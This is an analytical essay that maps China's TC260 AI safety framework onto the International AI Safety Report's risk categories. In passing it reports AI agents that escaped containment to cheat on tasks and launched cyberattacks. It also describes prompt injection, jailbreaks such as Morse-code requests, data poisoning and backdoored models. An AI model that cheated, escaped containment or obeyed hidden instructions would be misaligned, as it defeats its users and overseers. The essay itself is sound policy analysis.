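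Some of the dropped subjects still appear in the 2026 report for other purposes. It now treats AI's electricity use as a possible limit on training larger models, and it uses a privacy breach, in which an agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool, as an example of unreliability. It also touches on the earlier concern about single points of failure, noting that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

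The Report was meant to complement the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the panel's seven domains, among them "security, systems and environmental implications" and "human rights, information and democracy". The domain titles name the environment but not bias, privacy or copyright, though bias and privacy would fit under human rights. The panel also covers the economy and personal autonomy, which the Report kept. Bengio, who leads the Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa.

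### Where the sorting helps and where it strains

Malicious use and malfunctions are separate categories, and they call for different remedies. A criminal whose account a company closes can open another, or download an open-weight model and work offline. Many of the measures that the International AI Safety Report discusses under malicious use therefore restrict access or try to catch the person, such as vetting users or screening orders for synthetic DNA. For reliability problems, it discusses engineering measures, such as training models on difficult inputs and letting them look up facts in a database. Neither kind of measure would help translators who lose work to an AI product that works well. For them, the report considers slower deployment and retraining, and it describes mixed results from retraining.

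Intent is often hard to establish, however, and manipulation is the clearest example. The International AI Safety Report lists it under malicious use but acknowledges that some of the harm is unintentional. A company that designs a companion app to hold users' attention may neither want nor notice that some become dependent. Training can also reward a model for manipulating people without its developer intending it, which looks more like a malfunction. The report discusses emotional dependence under both manipulation and human autonomy, with cross-references between the two passages.

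Attacks on AI systems also cross the boundary between malicious use and malfunctions. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The attacker is acting maliciously and the agent is malfunctioning, so the 2026 edition describes the technique under both cyberattacks and reliability.

Loss of control does not quite fit the definition of a malfunction either. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. Such a system would be doing what its user intended, so it would not be malfunctioning under the glossary's definition. They also distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer govern the outcome. They cover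 this partly under human autonomy, a systemic risk.

The systemic category is defined in terms of society, but most of the evidence on autonomy concerns individuals, such as a clinician who loses a skill. Bengio and colleagues call the possible effects on whole institutions "highly speculative". Privacy, which was classed as a systemic risk in 2025, fit the category even less well. An accidental leak of training data resembles a malfunction, and a criminal who uses AI to work out someone's secrets is using it maliciously.

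The report's categories also do not fully cover harm that occurs when well-meaning people use a system that works as designed. Suppose one hospital's scheduling software fills every shift, as its makers intended, but leaves exhausted nurses on duty. Nobody meant harm, the software did not fail, and a problem at one hospital is too small to count as a systemic risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 edition from the field of system safety, argues that reliability is not the same as safety and criticises that edition's focus on technical remedies. The 2025 edition partly fills the gap by counting the use of AI for unsuitable tasks as a reliability issue. The 2026 edition has a broader chapter on managing risk, including a section on how societies can absorb and recover from harm.

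### Updates since February 2026

The Report's team can also publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in October 2025. It covered AI systems that reason step by step and work alone for longer, and the consequences for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI. All of these subjects were already in the 2025 list.

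The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). No Key Update appears to have followed it, so its three categories and eight sub-categories still stood in early December 2026.

In the Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real cyberattack that general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish by itself, and judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks autonomously. Those incidents make the statement about cyberattacks out of date, but they do not by themselves amount to loss of control as the Report defines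 it, which would require control to be impossible or extremely costly to regain.

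## Are "inherent risks" the same as malfunctions?

Inherent risks and malfunctions overlap only in part, although the terms sound similar, since one refers to risks that arise in the technology and the other to systems that fail. Of the 13 inherent entries in Framework 1.0, three correspond only to malfunctions in the 2026 Report, three to both malfunctions and malicious use, and two only to malicious use. The other five have no counterpart among the Report's eight risks.

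### The mapping rules

Each comparison starts from what the Chinese entry describes, whatever its title, and has one of four results:

- Full match: one entry in the Report covers all or nearly all of the Chinese entry.
- Partial match: one of the Report's three categories covers a substantial part of the Chinese entry, and the rest has no place in the list.
- Split: the Report's material on the subject lies in two or more categories.
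- No match: none of the Report's listed risks covers the subject.

Three further rules apply to doubtful cases. A passage in the Report's chapter on managing risk does not count, because that chapter covers remedies and obstacles. A boxed passage inside the risk chapter counts, even if the surrounding section is about something else. Where a Chinese entry names both a cause and the resulting harm, and the Report covers only the harm, the result is a partial match. This last rule favours the view that inherent risks are malfunctions, because it allows careless data labelling to count as a reliability problem based on the wrong answers it produces.

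| Inherent entry in 1.0 | Result for the 2026 Report | Category in the 2026 Report | Heading that only the 2025 edition had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability | No match | None | None |
| Bias and discrimination | No match | None | Bias (malfunctions): full match |
| Weak robustness | Partial | Malfunctions | None |
| Stealing and tampering | Partial | Malicious use | None |
| Unreliable output | Full | Malfunctions | None |
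| Adversarial attack | Split | Malicious use, malfunctions | None |
| Unlawful collection and use of data | No match | None | Privacy, copyright (systemic risks): partial match |
| Improper content and poisoning in training data | Split | Malfunctions, malicious use | Copyright (systemic risks), for content that infringes it |
| Careless labelling of data | Partial | Malfunctions | Bias (malfunctions) |
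| Data leaks | Split | Malfunctions, malicious use | Privacy (systemic risks) |
| Defects and backdoors in development tools | Partial | Malicious use | None |
| Attacks on computing infrastructure | No match | None | None |
| Supply-chain disruption | No match | None | None |

Other readers could classify some of these entries differently. The robustness entry mentions deliberate interference, so it could count as split. If a match required the Report to discuss the cause as well as the harm, careless labelling would have no match. With both changes, only unreliable output would correspond to malfunctions alone. Using the 2025 edition, which has a heading on bias, would instead raise the number of such entries from three to four.

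### Where the two lists agree

The two categories match most closely on hallucination. In 1.0, TC260 uses the word for a model generating untrue content and presenting it as fact, and Bengio and colleagues use it the same way. One of their examples is an AI system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. In 3.0, TC260 moved the entry from fifth place to first and added the explanation that models learn about a complex world from limited data and decide by statistics, so their judgements cannot be absolutely reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have become less common, but that no combination of methods yet makes AI systems reliable enough for critical fields.

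Bias was a full match between the framework's inherent risks and the malfunctions in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio listed sources of bias at eight stages, from collecting data to learning from users' feedback, including the omission of relevant features from a dataset. In version 3.0, TC260 also traces bias to the features and weights that developers choose, as well as to poor data. The two documents differ on how far bias can be removed. In version 1.0, TC260 asks developers to eliminate as many discriminatory tendencies as possible. Bengio reported mathematical results suggesting that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, though some researchers think a system can largely meet several.

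A recruitment tool, for example, might apply one pass mark to everyone, or it might select the same share of male and female applicants. It cannot do both if a smaller share of one sex reaches the pass mark. Calling either approach a malfunction assumes that people agree on what the tool should do, but they often disagree about what is fair.

Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. In Framework 1.0, TC260 explains that large neural networks are sensitive to complex surroundings, so their performance may drop and they may make wrong decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe the same fault as failure on unfamiliar inputs, such as when an image classifier makes mistakes because the lighting or background has changed. The match is only partial because TC260 also includes malicious interference, while the Report's reliability section focuses on unintended failures.

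Careless data labelling can cause both unreliable and biased output. People label much of the data models learn from, and TC260's Framework 1.0 warns of incomplete instructions, unqualified labellers and errors. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives the example of labellers who marked the speech of people from poorer backgrounds as unprofessional. The 2026 edition has no such entry, though its chapter on managing risk says that human error and bias limit the training of models on people's ratings.

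### Attacks on the AI system

Six of the inherent risks listed in Framework 1.0 wholly or partly concern attacks on an AI system or the equipment behind it. These are the hardest to fit into the Report's categories, because someone intends harm and the AI is the target.

An adversarial attack uses an input designed to mislead a model, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 widened this into an entry on injection attacks, which covers instructions that lead a model past its safety rules and direct changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues discuss how common such attacks are, mainly in their chapter on managing risk. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and one known trick is to write a forbidden request in Morse code. According to AI developers'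 figures, attackers who hid instructions in outside content succeeded less often against models released in 2025 than against earlier ones, but their success rate within ten attempts was still relatively high.

When a user tricks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, it is also unclear whether the model has malfunctioned. The definition of malfunction refers to the intentions of the "developer or user", and the model has done what its user intended but not what its developer intended.

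The 1.0 entry on training data covers false, biased or unlawful material that developers carelessly let in, as well as "poisoning", in which attackers insert errors on purpose. Careless data selection leads to unreliable answers, which are malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues discuss poisoning in a box on attacks against AI systems, within the section on cyberattacks. In 3.0, TC260 extended poisoning to the documents, web pages and stored memories that a system consults after training.

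Version 1.0 also puts stealing and tampering in one entry, although they affect a model differently. A tampered model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave in a particular way. A stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner, so it has not malfunctioned. TC260 first mentions the commercial harms of intellectual property infringement and lost business secrets. Bengio and colleagues treat poor cybersecurity as a "risk factor" that makes it easier for criminals to obtain and misuse an AI system.

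Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with power when they discuss tampering. Some researchers fear that a small group could secretly influence how highly capable models behave. Others expect ordinary security measures to prevent this. Experimenters have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that tampering is possible than any estimate of how often it happens.

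Three other entries in 1.0 concern the surroundings of the model:

- Data leaks may result from improper handling, unauthorised access or questions designed to extract secrets. The Report includes accidental leaks among reliability failures and deliberate extraction among attacks.
- Defects and backdoors in development tools give attackers a way in. The Report briefly mentions attackers who manipulate AI components before deployment.
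- Computing infrastructure faces theft of processing time and threats that spread from one group of machines to another. The Report has no entry on this subject. An AI-assisted attack on a data centre would fit under cyberattacks, but TC260's concern is the target, whatever tool the attacker uses.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes two properties that help to explain why these entries are awkward. One is intent, meaning whether anybody wanted the harm. The other is competence, meaning whether a model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Combining them gives four cases, and the Report's categories can then be applied to an example of each:

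| | The AI performs the task well | The AI fails at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends harm | A criminal gets useful help with malicious software: malicious use | Hidden instructions make an assistant act against its user: malicious use and malfunctions |
| Nobody intends harm | An AI skilfully pursues a goal that nobody meant to set: malfunctions, as loss of control | A chatbot invents a discount: malfunctions, as unreliability |

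Attacks on AI systems can fit both of the Report's descriptions, as prompt injection does. The Report defines malicious use as using "something, such as an AI system" to cause harm. That wording could cover every attack on an AI system, even one that uses no AI, such as an employee spoiling training data with an ordinary text editor. But on that reading, malicious use would also include physical attacks such as setting fire to a data centre.

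### Conditions that make harm more likely

Some of the risks the framework lists as inherent are conditions that can lead to harm but aren't harmful in themselves. Chin calls such a condition a "risk source", an element that can create risk alone or combined with others. Poor explainability is the clearest example. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 warns that nobody can fully follow how a deep-learning model reaches its output, so developers struggle to predict errors, correct them quickly or work out who was responsible.

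The International AI Safety Report largely agrees with TC260 that AI models are hard to explain. It notes that a model may have trillions of parameters, with each piece of information spread across many of them, and that current methods for looking inside rely on major simplifying assumptions. It adds that this makes it harder to set testing standards and assign liability. But the report covers the problem in its chapter on managing risk, as a gap in scientific understanding, because a model can be impossible to explain and still give correct answers for years.

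Opacity may itself be a harm, but that does not make it a malfunction. If a bank refuses someone a loan and nobody can say why, that person may feel wronged even if the refusal was correct. This is a reasonable argument for listing explainability among risks, but the model may still be working exactly as its developer and the bank intended.

In version 3.0, TC260 added another condition, unreliable safety mechanisms, which covers both closed and open-source models. The developer of a closed model designs its safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Anyone can weaken or remove the rules in an open-source model, and the developer cannot fix every copy. The International AI Safety Report describes the same weakness in openly released models, again in its chapter on managing risk.

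### Faults in law

Suppose a company collects private messages without consent and uses them to train a translation system. In Framework 1.0, this case belongs under inherent risks, because TC260 lists the unlawful collection and use of data there. The collection is not a malfunction, because the system works as its developer intended. It is not malicious use either, because the company may have wanted only a good product.

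Chinese law helps to explain the entry. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's analysis, China's data protection law relies mainly on consent, requires companies to disclose exhaustively how they process personal data, and restricts transfers abroad. "Important data", which may affect national security or the public interest, cannot leave the country without government approval, so developers who train on it may have to keep their servers in China. For these developers, unlawful data is a practical risk even if the finished model works correctly.

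The 2025 Report discussed many of these issues under privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition mentions unlawful data only when discussing secrecy about training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep this data confidential, such as security and competition, but note that confidentiality can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

In version 3.0, TC260 extended the legal side with an entry on training data of unclear origin. It applies to developers who keep no records, even if all their data turns out to be lawful. Another new entry covers false statements about individuals, such as a chatbot inventing a criminal conviction for a real person. The Report would class that error as a hallucination, while TC260 treats it as a failure to protect the quality of personal information, and therefore a data risk.

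### How 3.0 changes the count

Version 3.0 is closer to the Report's malfunctions than 1.0 was. The same rules give these results for the two editions:

| Category in the 2026 Report | 1.0 (13 entries) | 3.0 (17 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions only | 3 | 7 |
| Malfunctions and malicious use | 3 | 2 |
| Malicious use only | 2 | 3 |
| No match | 5 | 5 |

The seven inherent risks in version 3.0 are hallucinations, weak robustness, improper training content, careless labelling, false statements about individuals, defects in synthetic data, and behaviour that departs from expectations. Part of the increase comes from tidier drafting, since TC260 took deliberate poisoning out of the entry on improper content. The other three additions describe new ways for a model to go wrong. For example, models repeatedly trained on synthetic data may lose rare information and accumulate errors.

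Even so, ten of the 17 entries in 3.0 are not plain malfunctions. The five without a match are unreliable safety mechanisms, poor explainability, bias, unclear data origins and supply-chain disruption. Bias would again move to malfunctions if the 2025 heading were counted.

### Components and causes of harm

TC260 sorts inherent risks by the component that has the weakness, while Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how harm comes about. Most of the mismatches follow from this difference.

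Suppose an electricity company's AI assistant quotes the wrong tariffs because its training data is faulty. Under version 1.0 of the Framework, this is a data risk whether an employee mislabelled the training examples by mistake or a former employee altered them out of spite. Under the Report, the mistake leads to a malfunction, while the deliberate alteration is an attack.

The countermeasures in 1.0 support this reading. TC260 links the same measure, secure development standards, to five of the six entries on models and algorithms: bias, weak robustness, stealing and tampering, unreliable output and adversarial attack. These are quite different kinds of harm, but they share a remedy because the same developers build and maintain the model.

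Sorting by component also explains why some entries are not technical failures. Unlawful collection is a problem with the data, and a chip that a company cannot buy is a missing component. The headings describe these risks better than TC260's explanation in version 1.0, which attributes inherent risks to "technical flaws". Collecting messages without consent is a legal fault, and the resulting dataset may have no technical flaws.

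### The best case for treating them as the same

The strongest argument for equating the two terms is that the Report's glossary does not require a malfunction to have an accidental cause. An assistant that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions has still failed its user. Bengio and colleagues also define robustness to include resistance to malicious users, and one of their box titles states that deliberate attacks can cause AI systems to fail.

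On that broad reading, ten of the 13 inherent risks in Framework 1.0 are at least partly malfunctions, if bias counts as a malfunction, as it did in 2025. The exceptions are poor explainability, unlawful data and supply-chain disruption. Engineers may also find the broad reading sensible, because training a model on difficult inputs helps against both accidental failures and attacks.

Under the broad reading, however, attacks count as malfunctions, so the Report's distinction between malfunctions and malicious use no longer separates cases where someone should look for a culprit from cases where no one needs to. Bengio and colleagues limit their reliability section to unintended failures and put their fuller discussion of attacks on AI under malicious use, which suggests that they do not intend the broad reading.

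Some malfunctions also fall outside the inherent group. When an AI system's hallucination causes a self-driving car to crash or a patient to receive the wrong treatment, Framework 1.0 classifies the danger as an application risk. It classifies loss of control, the Report's other malfunction, as an ethical risk.

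## Where do the cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks go?

The application risks in Framework 1.0 fit the Report's list better than the inherent risks do. Twelve of the 13 application entries have at least a partial counterpart among the eight risks in the 2026 Report, compared with eight of the 13 inherent entries. Of the twelve, only cyberattacks, "cognitive warfare" and AI that escapes human control match fully. The table uses the same mapping rules as the one for inherent risks.

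| Heading in 1.0 | Application entry | Result | Counterpart in the 2026 Report | Heading that only the 2025 edition had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Unsafe information and content | Split | Criminal activity (malicious use), reliability (malfunctions), human autonomy (systemic risks) | Bias, privacy, copyright |
| Cyberspace | Unlabelled output and defeated identity checks | Partial | Criminal activity (malicious use) | None |
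| Cyberspace | Secrets that staff type into AI services | No match | None | Privacy (systemic risks): partial match |
| Cyberspace | Cyberattacks | Full | Cyberattacks (malicious use) | None |
| Cyberspace | Flaws passed on when developers reuse models | Partial | Reliability (malfunctions) | Single points of failure (systemic risks) |
| Real-world | Failures in essential services | Partial | Reliability (malfunctions) | None |
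| Real-world | Crime | Partial | Several entries, all under malicious use | None |
| Real-world | Weapons and other dual-use technology | Partial | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks (malicious use) | None |
| Cognitive | Information cocoons | Partial | Human autonomy (systemic risks) | None |
| Cognitive | Cognitive warfare | Full | Influence and manipulation (malicious use) | None |
| Ethical | Discrimination and the intelligence divide | Partial | Labour market impacts (systemic risks) | Bias (malfunctions), research divide (systemic risks) |
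| Ethical | Upheaval in the social order | Partial | Labour market impacts (systemic risks) | None |
| Ethical | AI that escapes human control | Full | Loss of control (malfunctions) | None |

### Cyberspace risks

Cyberattacks are the clearest match. TC260 lists finding and exploiting software flaws, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, scanning networks, phishing and other ways of tricking people, and warns that AI makes all of them easier to carry out. Bengio and colleagues describe the same effect, noting that underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who could not have written them. They discuss phishing under manipulation instead of cyberattacks, but both subjects belong to malicious use. They also pay more attention to defenders. The skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner find and patch it first,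 and they are uncertain which side will gain more.

TC260's entry on identity checks only partly matches Bengio and colleagues' malicious use category, because it combines two problems. The first is realistic AI-generated images, audio and video that get past face or voice recognition. Bengio and colleagues cover this well, describing how criminals use a victim's voice or likeness to authorise bank transfers or to persuade technical staff to hand over passwords. The second is that people may not know they are dealing with AI. In one study, participants who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for a human's 77% of the time. For Bengio and colleagues, this confusion matters mainly because it helps fraudsters, while TC260 lists it as a risk in its own right. An honest company that puts an unlabelled chatbot on its help page would therefore come under TC260's entry but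 not under malicious use.

TC260's main remedy for the confusion is clear labelling, but the evidence that labelling works is modest. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's success at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%.

The entry on information and content is the broadest in the group. It covers false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement, as well as models that produce illegal material when a user supplies harmful text. If a chatbot answers an ordinary question with an invented news story about a bank running out of cash, the Report would class the story as a hallucination, which is a malfunction. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write the same story to make people move their savings, it is malicious use. Bengio and colleagues also worry, under human autonomy, that a large volume of slightly wrong AI content could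 make it harder for people to inform themselves, which would be a systemic risk. Information and content is the only application entry whose risks fall under all three of the Report's categories. The entry also mentions "ideological security", which has no counterpart in any of the three.

Another entry covers staff typing secrets into AI services, such as an official who pastes an internal memo into a public chatbot to get a summary. This is hard to place in the 2026 Report, because the official has no malicious intent, the chatbot doesn't malfunction, and one leaked memo is too small to be a systemic risk. The Report's nearest case is an agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool, but there the AI made the mistake. The 2025 Report's privacy heading would cover part of the Chinese entry, although TC260 is more concerned with business and government secrets than with personal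 data.

Developers often build products by further training an existing foundation model, and a security flaw in the original can pass to everything built on it. The Report's risk chapter touches on this only in its warning about agents built on the same model. The 2025 edition's section on single points of failure was a closer match, but it dealt with many organisations relying on the same few systems, while TC260 describes a flaw that spreads through adapted copies of a model.

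### Real-world risks

TC260 names finance, energy, telecommunications, transport and medicine as fields where hallucinations, wrong decisions, breakdowns or outside attacks could cause deaths or financial losses. Its entry also mentions "loss of control", but here the phrase means that operators can no longer steer a particular system.

Most of this entry corresponds to the Report's reliability challenges. The Report mentions misdiagnosis and wrongful denial of care, and singles out financial services and energy management as areas where a failing agent could do serious damage. The match is partial because the Report covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out many of the single-purpose systems in cars and hospitals, and because it discusses attacks on AI mainly under malicious use.

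Both documents have an entry on crime, but the crimes are mostly different. TC260's entry is about crimes such as terrorism and drug dealing, and describes AI that teaches criminal techniques, hides illegal acts or makes tools for them. The Report's section is about the criminal use of fake content. One study it cites estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

A drug dealer who asks a chatbot how to disguise payments therefore fits the Chinese entry but not the Report's section. The Report's section covers a pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate, but the Chinese entry on crime mentions nothing similar. The Chinese entry also overlaps with other parts of the Report, which discusses extremist propaganda under manipulation and criminal software under cyberattacks. All of this is malicious use, so the categories partly match, though their titles suggest a full match.

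Both documents warn that AI could reduce the skill needed to make weapons, but TC260's entry also covers nuclear weapons, missiles and cyber weapons. The Report has one entry for biological and chemical weapons and another for cyberattacks. It mentions nuclear risks only when describing how the AI company Anthropic decides when a model needs stronger safeguards, and it does not discuss missiles.

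The Report also has less evidence on chemical risks than on biological ones, because researchers have tested them less. Bengio and colleagues consider specialised tools that design proteins or other molecules, as well as chatbots. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. In a separate experiment, researchers made trivial changes to a tool built to make molecules less toxic, and it made them more toxic instead. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices, as TC260 fears, or mainly makes people who already have the expertise more efficient.

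### Cognitive risks

TC260 uses "cognitive warfare" to mean using AI to spread fake news and extremist content, interfere in other countries' affairs, and run social media bots that influence which subjects people discuss. The Report's entry on influence and manipulation covers nearly all of this. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with a claim by 21.2 percentage points, almost as much as real covert propaganda did (23 points). Another study found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

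These experiments measure what people report soon after reading a text or talking to a model, so they are weak evidence about whether a campaign could change a country's politics. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their products found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. The two documents also differ over who suffers the harm. TC260 is concerned about sovereignty and social order, while Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about individuals who lose control over their own beliefs and behaviour. A reader who defines a risk by its victim could reasonably call this a partial match.

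An "information cocoon" forms when a service learns a user's habits and preferences and then supplies only information that suits them, so the user rarely sees an opposing view. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the user may enjoy the service. The Report's closest passage, on information environments, is in its section on human autonomy. It describes sycophantic chatbots and notes that AI-generated content improves access to information but complicates its diversity and accuracy.

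Information cocoons and sycophancy work through different mechanisms. If someone doubts that a vaccine is safe, a news feed can create a cocoon by showing that person only sceptical articles, all accurately reported, while a sycophantic chatbot may give a weaker answer than it should when asked directly about the evidence. The Report's data on personalised persuasion also don't show how harmful cocoons are, because the studies tested the messages people received and not the ones they missed. Some of these studies found that tailoring a message to its reader added about three percentage points to its effect, and others found little or no benefit.

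### Ethical risks

The Framework's three ethical entries fall under two of the Report's categories, and the Report does not treat any of their counterparts as an ethical issue.

TC260 first warns that AI could sort people by behaviour, status and personality and treat some groups worse, and that an "intelligence divide" between regions could widen. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered both risks, but in different categories. The 2026 edition has no bias heading, so only the divide fits its list, under labour market impacts. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could raise economic growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. They also report that over half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies.

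The Report covers in detail the changes to work named in the entry on social order. According to one study it cites, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones include tasks that AI could perform or assist with. On education, the Report raises the question, in its discussion of human autonomy, of whether children's early use of AI will influence how their skills develop. It does not discuss customs or childbirth. The last ethical entry, on AI that escapes human control, matches the Report's loss of control category.

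### Why one heading leads to several categories

Because the headings in 1.0 name the domain where harm occurs and the Report's categories describe how it comes about, every Chinese heading leads to at least two of the Report's categories, as the number of entries in each shows:

| Heading in 1.0 | Malicious use only | Malfunctions only | Systemic risks only | All three categories | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
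| Cyberspace (5) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real-world (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical (3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting risks by domain lets regulators classify an incident before they know its cause. After a driverless bus crashes, investigators may need months to find out whether the software failed or somebody attacked it. A transport regulator can file the crash under the Framework's real-world heading on the first day, but can't place it in the Report's categories until the cause is known.

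The disadvantage appears when someone has to choose a remedy. TC260 offers two technical measures for cyberspace risks: a mechanism to prevent interference with a running model, and safeguards for sensitive data in its output. Neither would stop criminals from using AI to attack other people's computers, although removing features open to abuse, a measure listed under real-world risks, might help. For cognitive risks, TC260 wants strict limits on profiling users and better technology for detecting AI-generated content. Limits on profiling may weaken information cocoons but would do little against a propaganda office that sends everyone the same false video. Detection could help expose the video but would do little against cocoons, which can consist entirely of genuine articles.

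### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

Version 2.0 moved the ethical entries into the derivative group, which brought the Framework closer to the Report's systemic risks. The passage on falling demand for labour corresponds directly to labour market impacts, and the warnings about emotional dependence and the loss of independent learning fit human autonomy better than information cocoons do. The Report discusses both subjects under human autonomy, including an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort.

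The derivative group still differs from the Report's systemic risks. It includes escape from human control, which the Report lists as a malfunction, and the use of electricity, land and water, which only the 2025 edition listed as a risk.

The new headings for agents and embodied AI, which open the application chapter of TC260's 3.0, change the mapping more. The entries on how agents use tools and memory resemble two failures that the Report lists under reliability, in which an agent mishandles a tool or loses track of information it needs for the task. The embodied AI entry on cooperation among many machines resembles the Report's account of failures between several agents. None of the Report's eight entries is specifically about robots, although its scope includes them.

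Version 3.0 splits cybersecurity, a single subject in 1.0, into separate entries. Those on the spread of attack capabilities and the slower progress of defences both correspond to the Report's section on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues explain why defenders might fall behind. A power company needs proof that an AI security tool is reliable before installing it, and there are no standard methods for providing that proof, whereas an attacker can try a tool and see if it works.

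### How many of the 26 entries have a match?

Across both halves of Framework 1.0, four entries match fully, 12 match partially, four are split over several of the Report's categories, and six have no match. A strict count includes only the full matches, while a loose count includes everything except the six with no match. The table gives both counts, first for the 2026 list and then for the 2025 list.

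| Entries in Framework 1.0 | Strict, 2026 | Loose, 2026 | Strict, 2025 | Loose, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent (13) | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Application (13) | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| All (26) | 4 (15%) | 20 (77%) | 5 (19%) | 22 (85%) |

Switching to the 2025 list changes few results. Bias becomes a full match, while unlawful data collection and the secrets that staff type into AI services become partial matches. Information cocoons lose their match because the 2025 list had no heading for human autonomy. The application total stays at 12 because one gain and one loss cancel out. The matching rule matters far more than the edition. The same 26 entries are mostly unmatched under the strict rule and mostly matched under the loose one, so a single percentage for how far the documents agree would depend more on the rule than on the documents.

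Careful readers could also disagree about several entries:

- Cognitive warfare could drop to a partial match, because the Report does not share TC260's concern with sovereignty.
- Weapons could rise to a full match if two of the Report's entries may count together and the gap on nuclear weapons and missiles seems minor. Identity checks could rise too, if confusion about whether one is talking to AI counts as part of the Report's account of fake content.
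- Flaws passed on through reuse, the intelligence divide, careless data labelling and backdoors in development tools could all drop to no match, since each depends on a short passage or on the resulting harm alone.
- Bias could rise to a partial match with the 2026 list, because the Report gives biased medical information as one example of a hallucination.

Depending on these decisions, the strict count for 2026 is three to six entries (12% to 23%), and the loose count is 16 to 21 (62% to 81%). Other doubts affect the category without changing the count. For example, failures in essential services could be a split if outside attacks carry enough weight.

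Under all these choices, the application entries match at least as often as the inherent ones. This is probably because most application entries, like the Report's risk chapter, describe harm to people, while many inherent entries describe weaknesses that may or may not lead to harm.

The percentages also depend on how each document divides risks into entries, because nine of the 26 entries map wholly or partly to the Report's single entry on reliability. If TC260 had combined some of those nine, or if the Report had listed hallucinations, coding errors and agent failures separately, the percentages would be different even though the documents covered the same risks.

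### An earlier comparison of Chinese and other rules

Three months before Framework 1.0 appeared, Zeng and colleagues compared Chinese, American and European documents by a different method in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). They built a new list of risk categories from the documents themselves, then checked which categories each document covered. This avoids a problem with direct mapping, which tends to treat one document's list as the standard for the other.

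They collected eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The company policies were mainly rules about what customers may not do with the companies' models. Of the government policies, two came from the EU (its data protection regulation and the AI Act), one was the US executive order on AI of October 2023, and five were Chinese. The Chinese policies covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services, the ethical review of science, and basic security requirements that TC260 itself had issued.

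The researchers read the documents line by line, extracted each risk, and merged those that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google banned the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers placed both under a category for advice in heavily regulated industries. They sorted the risks by hand rather than with language models, which might have invented risks. The result has four levels. Its 314 specific risks are grouped into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests for AI models, uses the same four levels.

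Zeng and colleagues found that the Chinese rules covered 23 of the 45 categories, the EU's also 23, and the American order 20. They say all three share seven categories but name ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations, discrimination and unlawful activities. On those figures, between 30% and 43% of the Chinese categories also appeared in both other jurisdictions. That is higher than the strict count for Framework 1.0 and lower than the loose one, but the comparison is rough, because this range measures overlap with two other governments' rules, while the Framework counts measure overlap with one scientific report.

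Zeng and colleagues chose policies that included at least some binding restrictions, while neither the Framework nor the Report is binding. Zeng and colleagues also left out standards and guidelines that discuss general problems such as hallucination, and the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Their list is therefore mostly about what people should not do with AI, so it compares better with the application half of the Framework than with the inherent half.

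Some of the differences the researchers found also appear in 1.0. Only the Chinese rules had a category for disrupting social order, and China required extra ethical review for systems "capable of mobilizing public opinion and guiding social consciousness". The concerns behind the cognitive heading were thus part of Chinese regulation before TC260 wrote the Framework. China's rules on generative AI also named damage to a person's dignity, honour and reputation, which the researchers did not find in EU or American regulation. That difference has narrowed, because the Report now lists defamation among the criminal uses of AI content.

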